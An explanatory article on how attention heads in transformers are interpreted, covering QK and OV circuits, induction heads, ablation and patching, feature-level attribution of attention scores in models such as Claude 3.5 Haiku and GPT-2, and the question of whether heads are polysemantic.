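# Explaining Attention Heads in Transformers: Features, Circuits and Standards of Evidence

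## What is an attention head, and what would it mean to explain one?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. It moves information from one position in a text to another. At each position, the head gives weight to some of the positions so far, takes information from the vectors stored there, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, or 9,216 heads in total. Training adjusts the heads' parameters until the whole model predicts text well, and any division of labour among them develops through this process, without anyone assigning tasks.

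Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what a trained model's weights compute. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Attention heads were a good early target because their formula is short enough to take apart by hand, and because researchers can look directly at the attention pattern each head produces. A researcher who sees a head attend from every pronoun back to a person's name has the beginnings of an explanation. How good that explanation is depends on what the head writes once it attends, what it does in other texts, and what the researcher means by "explain".

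### From tokens to predictions

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of typically 50,000 entries or more. An embedding matrix, W_E, turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length (d_model) runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Each layer reads the stream and adds something to it. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, while the layer's other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The logits then become probabilities for the next token. Training raises the probability of the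 token that came next in the training text.

Layers only ever add to the stream. After ℓ layers it therefore holds a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out in this form:

xˡ = x⁰ + (attention output + MLP output of layer 1) + … + (attention output + MLP output of layer ℓ)

It is sensible to study one head at a time because each head contributes its own vector, which one can inspect, remove or replace. Textbooks describe stacking the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplying the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to running each head alone and summing the outputs. The formulas here leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each read. For a fixed input, most of it folds into the neighbouring weights, leaving a scaling factor.

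### One head, step by step

A head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. The first three each map a residual vector to a much shorter one, whose length, d_head, is often 64 or 128. W_O maps the result back to full length. The destination, i, is the position that receives information, and a source, j, is a position that supplies it. In the models discussed here, a source is never later than its destination.

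The head computes a query at the destination, qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, and a key at each source, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ. Their dot product, scaled down, is the score:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢᵀ kⱼ / √d_head = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ / √d_head

The right-hand side contains no queries or keys, only the two residual vectors and a single matrix between them, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. Mathematicians call such an expression bilinear: hold either vector fixed, and the score is a linear function of the other. A softmax then turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

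Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ), with k running over all positions up to i

These weights, which sum to one for each destination, are the attention pattern. Finally the head computes a value at each source, vⱼ = W_V xⱼ, averages the values using the weights, and sends the average through W_O. What it adds to the stream at position i is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

The head therefore acts entirely through two matrices. The QK circuit, W_QK, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, W_OV, determines what it writes when it attends there.

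This example is small enough to work by hand. The residual vectors have two coordinates and d_head is 1, so queries, keys and values are single numbers and the scaling factor is 1. The three tokens have the vectors x₁ = (2, 0), x₂ = (0, 1) and x₃ = (1, 1). The weights are W_Q = [0 1], W_K = [1 0] and W_V = [1 −1], and W_O puts its input into the second coordinate.

At position 3 the query is 1. The keys at the three positions are 2, 0 and 1, and so are the scores. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, and division gives the weights 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The values are 2, −1 and 0. Their weighted average is 1.24, so the head writes (0, 1.24) and the residual vector at position 3 changes from (1, 1) to (1, 2.24). The same steps at the other positions give the whole pattern:

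| Destination | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 3 | Vector written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | – | (0, 2.00) |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | – | (0, 1.64) |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | (0, 1.24) |

We can explain this head completely: its score is the destination's second coordinate times the source's first, and it writes the source's first coordinate minus its second. Reversing the signs in W_V would make the head write the opposite vector with exactly the same attention pattern, so a pattern alone is never enough to determine what a head does. Position 3 also gives itself almost a quarter of its attention, but receives nothing from it because the value there is zero. Elhage and colleagues found similar behavior in real heads, which often attend by default to certain tokens with small value vectors when nothing in the text matches. They scaled attention weights by the length of the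 value vector before plotting them.

In a real model, the coordinates of the residual stream have no readable meaning. The remedy in a one-layer model without MLPs is to multiply the embedding and unembedding matrices in, which gives two tables with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary:

full QK circuit: W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E
full OV circuit: W_U W_OV W_E

An entry in the QK table is the attention score for a given pair of destination and source tokens. An entry in the OV table is the amount by which full attention to a given source token raises or lowers the logit of a given next token. With 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read in full. But separating the two circuits lets us predict certain errors and then look for them in the weights. Suppose a head helps with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit must make the head attend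 from "in" and "at" back to "keep", and its OV circuit must raise the logits of "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep". Because the OV circuit has no access to the destination token, the head also raises the logit of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often saw errors of this type in the weights of their one-layer models.

Newer architectures change some details. In grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, several heads share one set of keys and values, though each keeps its own queries. Many models encode position by rotating queries and keys, so the matrix that combines two residual vectors into an attention score depends on the distance between their positions. With both changes, where a head attends can still be separated from what it writes.

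### Two heads that work together

In deeper models, a head reads vectors that earlier heads have already added to, so it may be impossible to understand one head without another. The standard example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in models with two attention layers and no MLPs. The circuit continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, it predicts C, whatever tokens A, B and C stand for.

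The circuit needs two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends from every position to the one just before it and copies information about the token there. The stream at C then holds both the token C and the information that B came just before it. The later one is the induction head. At the second B, its query comes from the token B, and its keys come from the stored information about which token preceded each earlier position. The query matches the key at C, so the head attends there. Its OV circuit copies the attended token by raising that token's logit, and the model predicts C.

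In the algebra this shows up as one extra term in the induction head's score. Write eᵢ for the embedding of the token at position i, and W′_OV for the OV circuit of the previous-token head. Leaving out scale, the score from i to j contains

eᵢᵀ W_QK W′_OV eⱼ₋₁

If the product of the two middle matrices pairs each token with itself, this term is large exactly when the token at i is the same as the token before j. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because one head's output feeds a later head's keys. A head's output can also feed a later head's queries or values. A one-layer model cannot do K-composition, because the key at C would contain no information about B.

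Even here, attention patterns give only part of the explanation. The induction head's pattern is informative because it shows the head attending to the token that will come next. The previous-token head's pattern shows that it attends one step back, but not that another head depends on it. The circuit needs at least two heads and can involve more. In a correction to their paper, Elhage and colleagues reported that two of the induction heads in their example model also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

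The name "induction head" has since gained a second meaning. For large models with MLPs, whose weights are much harder to read, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). Meeting this definition doesn't show that the head works through a previous-token head, which is a separate claim with [tests of its own](#).

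### Features, circuits and interventions

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for something identifiable, such as "a first name". The idea comes from work on image models. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues defined a feature as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer. They preferred directions to single neurons because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Attention heads may have the same problem, and some researchers suspect that the natural unit is an attentional feature, which need not correspond to a single head. Definitions of "feature" vary. Barez and colleagues require that a feature both predict a concept and causally affect the behaviour tied to it, so showing that something is a feature in their sense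 takes an experiment.

A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. Olah and colleagues built circuits out of features and the weights between them, while much of the later work uses whole heads and MLPs as the components, as in the induction circuit. How much a circuit has to cover is also open to dispute. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe a strict standard under which a mechanistic explanation must trace the complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads alone don't meet this standard, because a complete explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises the repeated pattern and how attending to the right token leads the model to predict it.

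To find out whether a component does anything, researchers intervene on it. Ablation removes its contribution, and there are three common ways to do so. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, on the reasoning that zero has no special meaning inside a network and that a component's constant part may be something later layers rely on. Resampling ablation uses the value that the component takes on some other input. In each case the measured effect is a difference,

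effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the component replaced)

where M is a number computed from the output, such as the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong answer. The size of the effect depends on the choice of M and on the replacement.

Patching puts an activation from one run into another, and resampling ablation is one form of it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". An experimenter saves a head's output on the Louvre prompt, inserts it during the Colosseum run, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". Both prompts are in English, name a landmark and lead up to a location, so patching a component that handles only what they share will have no effect. The experiment therefore picks out components that carry the difference between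 the prompts.

The direction of patching also matters. Inserting activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while inserting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. If the right answer needs only one of two heads, corrupting either head alone has no effect because the other still supplies the answer, but restoring either one brings the behaviour back. If the answer needs both heads, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. A head can therefore matter a great deal even when one of the two experiments shows no effect.

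### Four claims about a head

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give "What does this head do?" as an example of a question that leaves its target unstated. At least four different answers pass under that heading. Take a much-studied task in which a model completes a text such as "John and Mary went shopping. John handed the milk to" with "Mary". About some head, a researcher might say:

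1. It matters for this task.
2. On this task, it attends to the name that has not been repeated and copies it.
3. Copying names is most of what it does on the full distribution, that is, on the whole range of text the model was trained on.
4. Copying names is all it does.

An attention pattern can't support the claim that a head matters, because the claim is causal and the pattern is only a correlation between the head and the text. Ablation or patching on a set of task prompts can support it, preferably with a comparison to randomly chosen heads. A clear effect means that replacing this head's output in this way changes this measure on these prompts. As Joshi and colleagues stress, it does not mean that the head is the mechanism. It also doesn't show what the head contributes, since ablation would also damage the task if the head supplied something generic that every sentence about people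 needs. A null result is even weaker evidence, because other heads may compensate when one is removed.

A claim that the head copies the unrepeated name has to specify both of its circuits: what in the query and key produces the attention, and what the head then writes. Each part implies predictions that rival accounts do not. For instance, the head might instead write the information "the second name mentioned", which later layers use to retrieve the name itself. Prompts that put new names into the same sentence structure help separate these two accounts because they change the names but not their positions. The weights also help, since an OV circuit that copies names should raise the logit of nearly any name fed into it.

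Neither kind of evidence shows that name copying is the head's main role. Prompts written for the task all contain two names and a gap, while the training data also contains computer code, recipes and legal boilerplate. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results hold only for the prompts used. Showing that a mechanism is the head's main role requires an unselected sample of ordinary text and a measure of how much of the head's total effect the mechanism accounts for. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) deleted everything in a head except the mechanism they proposed and measured how much of the head's effect remained. The answer also depends on how positions are weighted. Many heads are inactive on most tokens, so a simple count of positions would make inactivity their main role, and weighting each position by the size of the head's effect can give a very different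 answer. It is also easy to confuse the share of a head's activity that serves a behaviour with the share of the behaviour that comes from the head. A head might do almost nothing but copy names and still contribute little to the model's handling of names.

Sampling can limit how often a head does something else, but it cannot prove that the head never does. If a researcher checks 3,000 randomly chosen occasions on which a head acts and finds no second role, one could still occur on up to about one occasion in a thousand, at 95 per cent confidence. Over a billion such occasions, that is a million cases. Earlier work on image models had the same problem. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) distinguished the claim that certain neurons fire reliably for curves from the claim of "purity", that they have no meaningful secondary function. To test purity, they examined images across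 the whole range of activation, including weak responses, and concluded that any second function would have to be rare. Olah and colleagues also conceded that their seven lines of argument about these neurons could not fully exclude an occasional other use. Reading the weights might rule out a second role in principle, but in practice it means accounting for billions of table entries, including many small ones that nobody understands.

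Evidence for a broad claim about what a head does is not enough to establish a narrower claim about what it does on particular prompts. A head that copies names in 90% of the cases where it acts may do something else on the prompts a researcher cares about, and only an experiment on those prompts would show whether it does.

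## How do researchers find out why a head attends where it does?

By the late 2010s, researchers often presented heat maps of attention weights as explanations of a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the weights do explain the output. They worked mostly with recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads a text word by word. In these models, a single attention layer computed an attention-weighted average of the vectors at all the words and passed it to a classifier.

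Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Neither was reliably true. In one negative film review, the network gave a high weight to "waste". They found another set of weights that favoured "was" but left the output at 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Across their datasets, the average rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance stayed below 0.5. It ranged from 0.5 to about 0.8 in simpler models, where the vector at each word contains information about that word alone. A likely reason for the mismatch is that a recurrent network mixes neighbouring words into each vector before the attention layer reads it, so attending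 to a position isn't the same as using the word there. Transformers also mix information between positions in each layer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the alternative weights did not come from any model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and picked a new set for each review. An average review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights unsurprisingly give the same answer. A second explanation also does not make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought a fairer test was to train a whole model to make the same predictions while attending to different words.

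Wiegreffe and Pinter managed to do this, but the new weights were less informative about the text. They tested the weights by using them in a simple classifier that sees each word without its context. On film reviews, the classifier scored 0.70 (out of 1) with the new weights, compared with 0.91 with the original weights and 0.86 with equal weights. On two news datasets, equal weights did almost as well as learned ones in the original network, so those datasets can't settle the question.

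Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether an explanation has to be plausible to people or faithful to the model's computation. They granted that the alternative models are a reason for caution for anyone who wants the one faithful explanation. But both papers took the weights as given and studied how they relate to the output. Neither explained why the network gave "waste" a high weight. For a transformer head, an explanation can start from the exact formula for the score, which is short and takes two residual vectors as input.

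### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used that formula to fill a gap in earlier work at Anthropic. Researchers there had been drawing attribution graphs, which show how a model processes one prompt as a network of features, with edges for the influence of one feature on another. To keep those influences linear, they froze every attention pattern at the values it took on the prompt. The graphs could therefore show that information moved from one word to another, but not why any head attended where it did.

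The new method, QK attribution, starts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a residual vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Suppose two features are active at the destination i and two at the source j:

xᵢ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + b + εᵢ
xⱼ = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + b + εⱼ

Here u₁, u₂, v₁ and v₂ are feature directions, and the numbers a and c are their activations, that is, how strongly each is present. The bias b is the same for every input, and the error ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Since the score is bilinear, we can multiply it out like a pair of brackets. Leaving out the scaling factor:

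xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ = a₁c₁(u₁ᵀW_QK v₁) + a₁c₂(u₁ᵀW_QK v₂) + a₂c₁(u₂ᵀW_QK v₁) + a₂c₂(u₂ᵀW_QK v₂)
 + (a₁u₁ + a₂u₂)ᵀW_QK b + bᵀW_QK(c₁v₁ + c₂v₂) + bᵀW_QK b
 + seven terms that contain εᵢ or εⱼ

The sixteen terms add up exactly to the score. In each of the first four, the bracket is a fixed number that depends only on the weights, while the activations depend on the text. The last step is to rank the terms by size and read the descriptions of the features in the largest ones. With invented numbers, the four feature pairs might look like this:

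| Query feature | Key feature | Activations | Fixed weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₂ | v₂ | 1 × 4 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| u₁ | v₁ | 3 × 2 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| u₂ | v₁ | 1 × 2 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| u₁ | v₂ | 3 × 4 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

If a bias term is large because the query bias interacts strongly with a key feature, the head tends to attend to that feature whatever the destination contains. Large error terms mean that the dictionary does not capture something the head uses. Analyzing models that rotate queries and keys takes an extra step, because the features do not represent distance.

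### Finding the heads that matter

QK attribution is only useful for the heads that carried the information in question. Kamath and colleagues therefore computed a head loading for each edge of the graph, meaning the amount that each head contributed to it. For a source feature v with activation c at position j, and a target feature t with activation a at position i, a head's loading is

Aᵢⱼ · c · a · (tᵀ W_OV v)

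This is the attention weight times the activations times a fixed number from the OV circuit.

The formula works only if the information passed through a single head. In the older graphs, two connected features could be many layers apart, and at each layer between them the influence could pass through any head or skip the layer. With 96 heads per layer, that gives 97 options at each layer and about 8.6 billion paths across five layers. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers, so that no path contains more than one head. The drawback is that influences through the MLPs are no longer linear, and the graph may describe only the one prompt. They had also tried placing features on the outputs of the attention layers, but reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error terms dominated the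 attributions.

### Cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku

The first case was induction. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The older graph showed an edge from the earlier "Sally" to this prediction, but not how the heads found the right word. QK attribution showed that the heads carrying the edge had two overlapping tendencies, one to attend to names in general and one to attend to names of aunts and uncles.

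Kamath and colleagues tested this by steering, which means scaling a feature up or down while the model runs. They turned down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads computed their keys. This did not change the OV circuit, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. Instead, the model began to predict generic aunt names. This is therefore better evidence about the cause of the attention than removing whole heads would be. However, the researchers had to steer a large group of heads, roughly 3–10% of those in the model. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, steering fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that the difference is due to self-repair, in which later heads make up for those that stop attending.

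Earlier heads carried the "aunt" information to "Sally". They matched a "first name" feature in the query with a "title before a name" feature in the key, which responds to words like "Aunt" and "Mr.". In the simplest induction circuit, a previous-token head moves such information by position alone. Position probably matters here too, for instance when a text contains several titles, but Kamath and colleagues did not study its role.

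One attention score can combine several separate matches, as an example with a longer name shows. When the prompt is about "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", "Mary" features in the query match "token after Mary" features in the key, and aunt-or-uncle features in the query match aunt-or-uncle features in the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with aunt-or-uncle, contribute little. Checking the key for any single property therefore could not reproduce the score.

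In another case, the model completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". Anthropic's researchers had guessed that certain heads turn a meaning into its opposite. They used head loadings to trace the step from "small" to "large" to a limited set of heads, and attributions to identify "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. Turning down the "opposite" features made the model predict synonyms of "small", such as "peu" and "faible". Turning down the "adjective" features had a similar but weaker effect.

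Kamath and colleagues studied a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The heads that fetched the answer matched a "correct answer" feature in the key with both the query's bias and query features for being about to answer such a question. The bias makes these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and the query features strengthen that tendency when the model is about to answer. In the steering test, the researchers suppressed "correct answer" on the tokens of option B and added it to those of A or C, and the model's choice changed as they had predicted. They could not work out what activated the feature at 1945, because error terms hid its inputs. Their account therefore explains the attention but not how the model computes the feature, which is most of the difficulty of answering the question. Luger, Kamath and colleagues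 (2026) later found in *HeadVis* that one of these heads does much more than answer multiple-choice questions.

Kamath and colleagues asked a model whether a banana is yellow and, in a second version, whether it is red. They expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. In both versions, broadly similar features at "banana" fed into the answer, but through different heads. Concordance heads, as they call them, attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and discordance heads did so when they clashed. Turning a "yellow" feature down and a "red" one up in the queries weakened the concordance heads' attention to "banana" and strengthened the discordance heads', and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The eigenvalues of W_QK,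 which don't depend on the autoencoder, provide further evidence, as they are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. Roughly, this means that concordance heads give high scores to similar vectors and discordance heads to dissimilar ones.

Luger and colleagues found an especially clear case in the same model using HeadVis, a tool they built to browse a head's behaviour across ordinary text. A head that scored well on a simple test for induction attended strongly from the word "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not occurred before, so ordinary induction could not explain this. The top pair in the QK attribution was a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

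They also ran OV attribution, which splits what the head writes into pairs of a feature at the attended position and a feature in the output. The top pair was "this token is a line break" and "predict a line break", the same as in a head that copies literally. So the head matches by sound but copies exactly. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, match opposites, or match words by their place in a list. All of these heads do "induction" if the word refers to what the OV circuit does, but their QK circuits need separate explanations.

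### From one prompt to a rule

An attribution is calculated for one pair of positions in one text, and the general rule it suggests can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku reads the year 1776 as two tokens, "1" and "776", and Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from the second to the first. The attributions on individual examples suggested that it does so for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tested the years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither the attributions nor the attention patterns had shown this cut-off.

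Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to get general rules directly from the weights of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model from OpenAI. They trained an SAE on the output of each head and asked which input features make a given output feature active. This depends on two scores. The attention score of a query feature and a key feature is the same fixed weight as in QK attribution. The value score measures how far the key feature pushes the output feature up or down once the head attends to it. When both scores are positive, they give a skip-gram rule such as "If … then", which means that the output feature should be active at "then" if "If" came earlier.

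The input dictionary has 24,576 features, which makes about 600 million possible pairs of query and key features. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 key features with the highest value scores and the 100 best query features for each of those, then ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, although the fit was worse in higher layers. The test was lenient because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts that did not activate it at all, so it contained few near misses that would show a rule was too broad.

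Some features also needed a rule about what must be absent. One first-layer feature is active at "com" when "://" came earlier, which makes it look like a feature for the ends of web addresses, but "twitter" in the same text suppresses it. The value score of "twitter" is almost zero (−0.007, against 0.119 for "://"), so it hardly lowers the feature's activation directly. But its attention score is higher, so it draws attention away from "://". Friedman and colleagues found such distractors for more than a quarter of the features even in the first layer. Adding a distracting word to the start of a text lowered the feature's activation, and adding more copies lowered it further. Someone who looks only at texts where the feature is active will rarely discover the distractor, because it is missing from most of them.

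### Competition between positions

The "twitter" example shows a weakness in any account of a single score, because attention depends on how that score compares with the scores at other positions. With the invented numbers in the table, treated as already scaled and without the bias and error terms, the score is 6.5, and the largest contribution, 4.0, comes from u₂ and v₂. A second position with v₂ at the same strength but no v₁ would score 4.0. The head would give the first position about twelve times as much weight as the second (e²·⁵ ≈ 12). This preference comes entirely from v₁ and not from the top-ranked pair, which adds 4.0 to both scores.

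Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions at every position, including negative ones, but have no automatic way to pick out the comparisons that matter. Luger and colleagues raise the related possibility that a head could follow a priority order, attending to A if it is present and otherwise to B, simply by giving A higher scores. Studying one pair of positions at a time would never reveal this order.

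One remedy is to explain a difference between scores. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, use what they call relative attention, the score at one position minus the average score at all the others. It is still bilinear, so they can split it up in the same way, but they do so without an SAE. Singular value decomposition writes the head's own matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

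W_QK = Σₖ σₖ pₖ rₖᵀ

where the vectors pₖ are all at right angles to one another, as are the vectors rₖ, and the number σₖ sets the strength of each piece. The score becomes Σₖ σₖ (xᵢᵀpₖ)(rₖᵀxⱼ). There are at most d_head terms and no error term. For relative attention, one replaces xⱼ with xⱼ minus the average of the other source vectors.

Any matrix can be split exactly this way, so the split alone is not evidence that the pieces mean anything. Franco and colleagues argue that training tends to align the pieces with features. They built a toy model whose features were all known and trained its head to attend whenever one particular feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, the top singular vectors pointed along those two features. They also proved that in this setting the trained matrix has a single piece, which matches the two features exactly if the model's features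 are spread evenly in all directions. When the head had to detect several pairs of features, each pair mostly got its own piece, as long as the head had enough dimensions.

Nobody knows a real model's true features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the hypothesis. If singular vectors line up with features, and only a few features matter each time a head attends to a token, then a few terms should account for most of the relative attention. They tested this on GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the task of completing "John and Mary" sentences with the right name. In the heads that earlier work had linked to this task, one to four terms were typically enough. This count somewhat understates how many terms matter, because it uses the smallest set of terms that reaches the total and so can leave out negative ones. But a separate measure of sparsity supports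 the finding, and the sparsity disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random. The largest terms often came from pieces of the matrix with small σₖ, which a researcher who kept only the strongest pieces would have discarded. These results fit the hypothesis but don't establish what any particular singular vector represents, and if a head uses more features than it has dimensions, some features must share singular vectors.

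*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) starts instead with a feature that the researcher chooses, such as the category of an item in a list. The researcher collects keys that match the query on that feature and keys that don't, keeps everything else the same, and subtracts the average query–key products of the second group from those of the first. The difference identifies the few dimensions in which the head compares that feature. Applied to two openly available models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, the method also shows which part of each attention score the chosen features don't explain. In toy models with known features, Lee and colleagues found that a head with more dimensions than it needed split a chosen feature into smaller independent parts, while a head with too few represented two features in the same dimensions.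 The features a researcher chooses may therefore differ from the ones the head uses.

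## Is a single head the right thing to explain?

QK attribution and the singular-vector methods look for structure inside one head at a time. This makes sense if training divides the work by head, and many researchers proceed as if it does. *HydraHead* (2026) reviews their findings and concludes that heads are meaningful functional units. Some researchers removed most of a model's heads with negligible loss of quality, and others traced the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 Small to 26 heads with seven types of role. But those roles describe what the heads do on one task. A head could do other things on other tasks, and several heads could share a function that none of them performs alone.

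### One head with three jobs

Luger and colleagues found an unusually clear example of a head with several functions in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier research had linked this line-width head to how the model breaks lines in fixed-width text. It attends from each newline to a previous one and computes the width of the line, with help from character-counting heads in the layer before. When Luger and colleagues browsed its attention on ordinary text, they saw that it also attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776 and between fragments of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret".

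Different tokens can produce similar vectors inside a head, so three behaviours that look distinct in the text might be a single one in the head's computation. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the query, key and output vectors for the token pairs on which the head's output was largest. They then ran principal component analysis (PCA), which projects vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors. The researchers labelled the pairs by behaviour using simple rules about the tokens, such as "a three-digit number directly after a 1", and did not use these labels in the projection.

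The clusters make it likely, but don't prove, that the head is polysemantic, meaning that it does several unrelated jobs. Vectors can differ a great deal in directions that don't affect the attention score, and Luger and colleagues use PCA only to generate hypotheses. They propose a more direct test, which involves finding weights for three separate heads that each perform one of the behaviours and checking that together they reproduce the original head's output. They have not yet run this test.

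Listing a head's jobs also doesn't fully describe them. Someone who had split this head into three distinct jobs would still have missed the unexpected cut-off at 1986.

### Why a head differs from a neuron

Neurons can be polysemantic too, like the one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. But a neuron's output is much more restricted than a head's. A neuron in an MLP computes a single number, a, and adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed direction. If both cats and cars activate the neuron, it writes along the same direction for both, and later layers can only distinguish them by using the outputs of other neurons. Superposition is the use of combinations of neurons to represent more features than there are neurons.

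A head can write in as many independent directions as it has dimensions. Suppose its OV circuit is the sum of two pieces,

W_OV = w₁v₁ᵀ + w₂v₂ᵀ

where w₁ and w₂ are at right angles. When the head attends fully to a token with residual vector x, it writes (v₁ᵀx)w₁ + (v₂ᵀx)w₂. If v₁ picks up only the "1" at the start of a year and v₂ only newlines, the head writes along w₁ in one case and along w₂ in the other. A later component that reads along w₁ receives the information about years from this head alone, without interference from the newlines. The head is then polysemantic without superposition, a possibility that Luger and colleagues point out and that neurons don't have.

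They have not determined whether the line-width head is like this. If it is, splitting it into three parts would be enough to explain it, but if other heads also contribute to its jobs, that explanation would be incomplete. *Beyond Components* (2025) also finds structure inside a single head. It uses singular value decomposition to divide a head labelled 9.6 into directions with separate functions, including marking salient entities and the start of a sequence.

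### How common are polysemantic heads?

In the most extensive survey, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% are polysemantic. They first trained an SAE for each of the model's 12 layers. For each layer, they joined the 12 heads' weighted averages of values, 64 numbers each, into a vector of 768 numbers and trained the SAE to rebuild it from a few features.

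Each feature direction dᵢ therefore consists of 12 slices, one per head. The length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature, so the share of feature i that belongs to head k is

hᵢₖ = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢⱼ‖

One of the researchers inspected the ten features with the highest shares for each head. In 14 heads, all ten seemed closely related. The other 130, or 90% of all the heads, counted as polysemantic.

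This was a strict standard for having one job, since one odd feature out of ten was enough to fail a head. Some odd features may have been mistakes by the autoencoder, and the person inspecting them may have missed a more abstract theme connecting all ten. But heads that passed could have further jobs outside their top ten. The ranking also ignores how often each feature is active, so a head could count as polysemantic because of a second job it rarely performs. Kissane and colleagues did confirm one polysemantic head without the autoencoder. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it both copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. They wrote prompts for each task and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Removing 10.2 did the most damage on both tasks.

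How many jobs a head has also depends on how broadly one defines a job. The answer-selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, fetches the correct option in a multiple-choice question, but Luger and colleagues found no such questions among the texts on which it was most active. In the examples they examined, its OV circuit always copied content from the attended token, while its QK circuit matched completely different features in a quiz, a sentiment-labelling task and a dialogue. Someone sorting those features by topic would call the head polysemantic. Yet in each case, when the model was about to produce a certain kind of content, the head seemed to attend to content of that kind that the model had marked as relevant.

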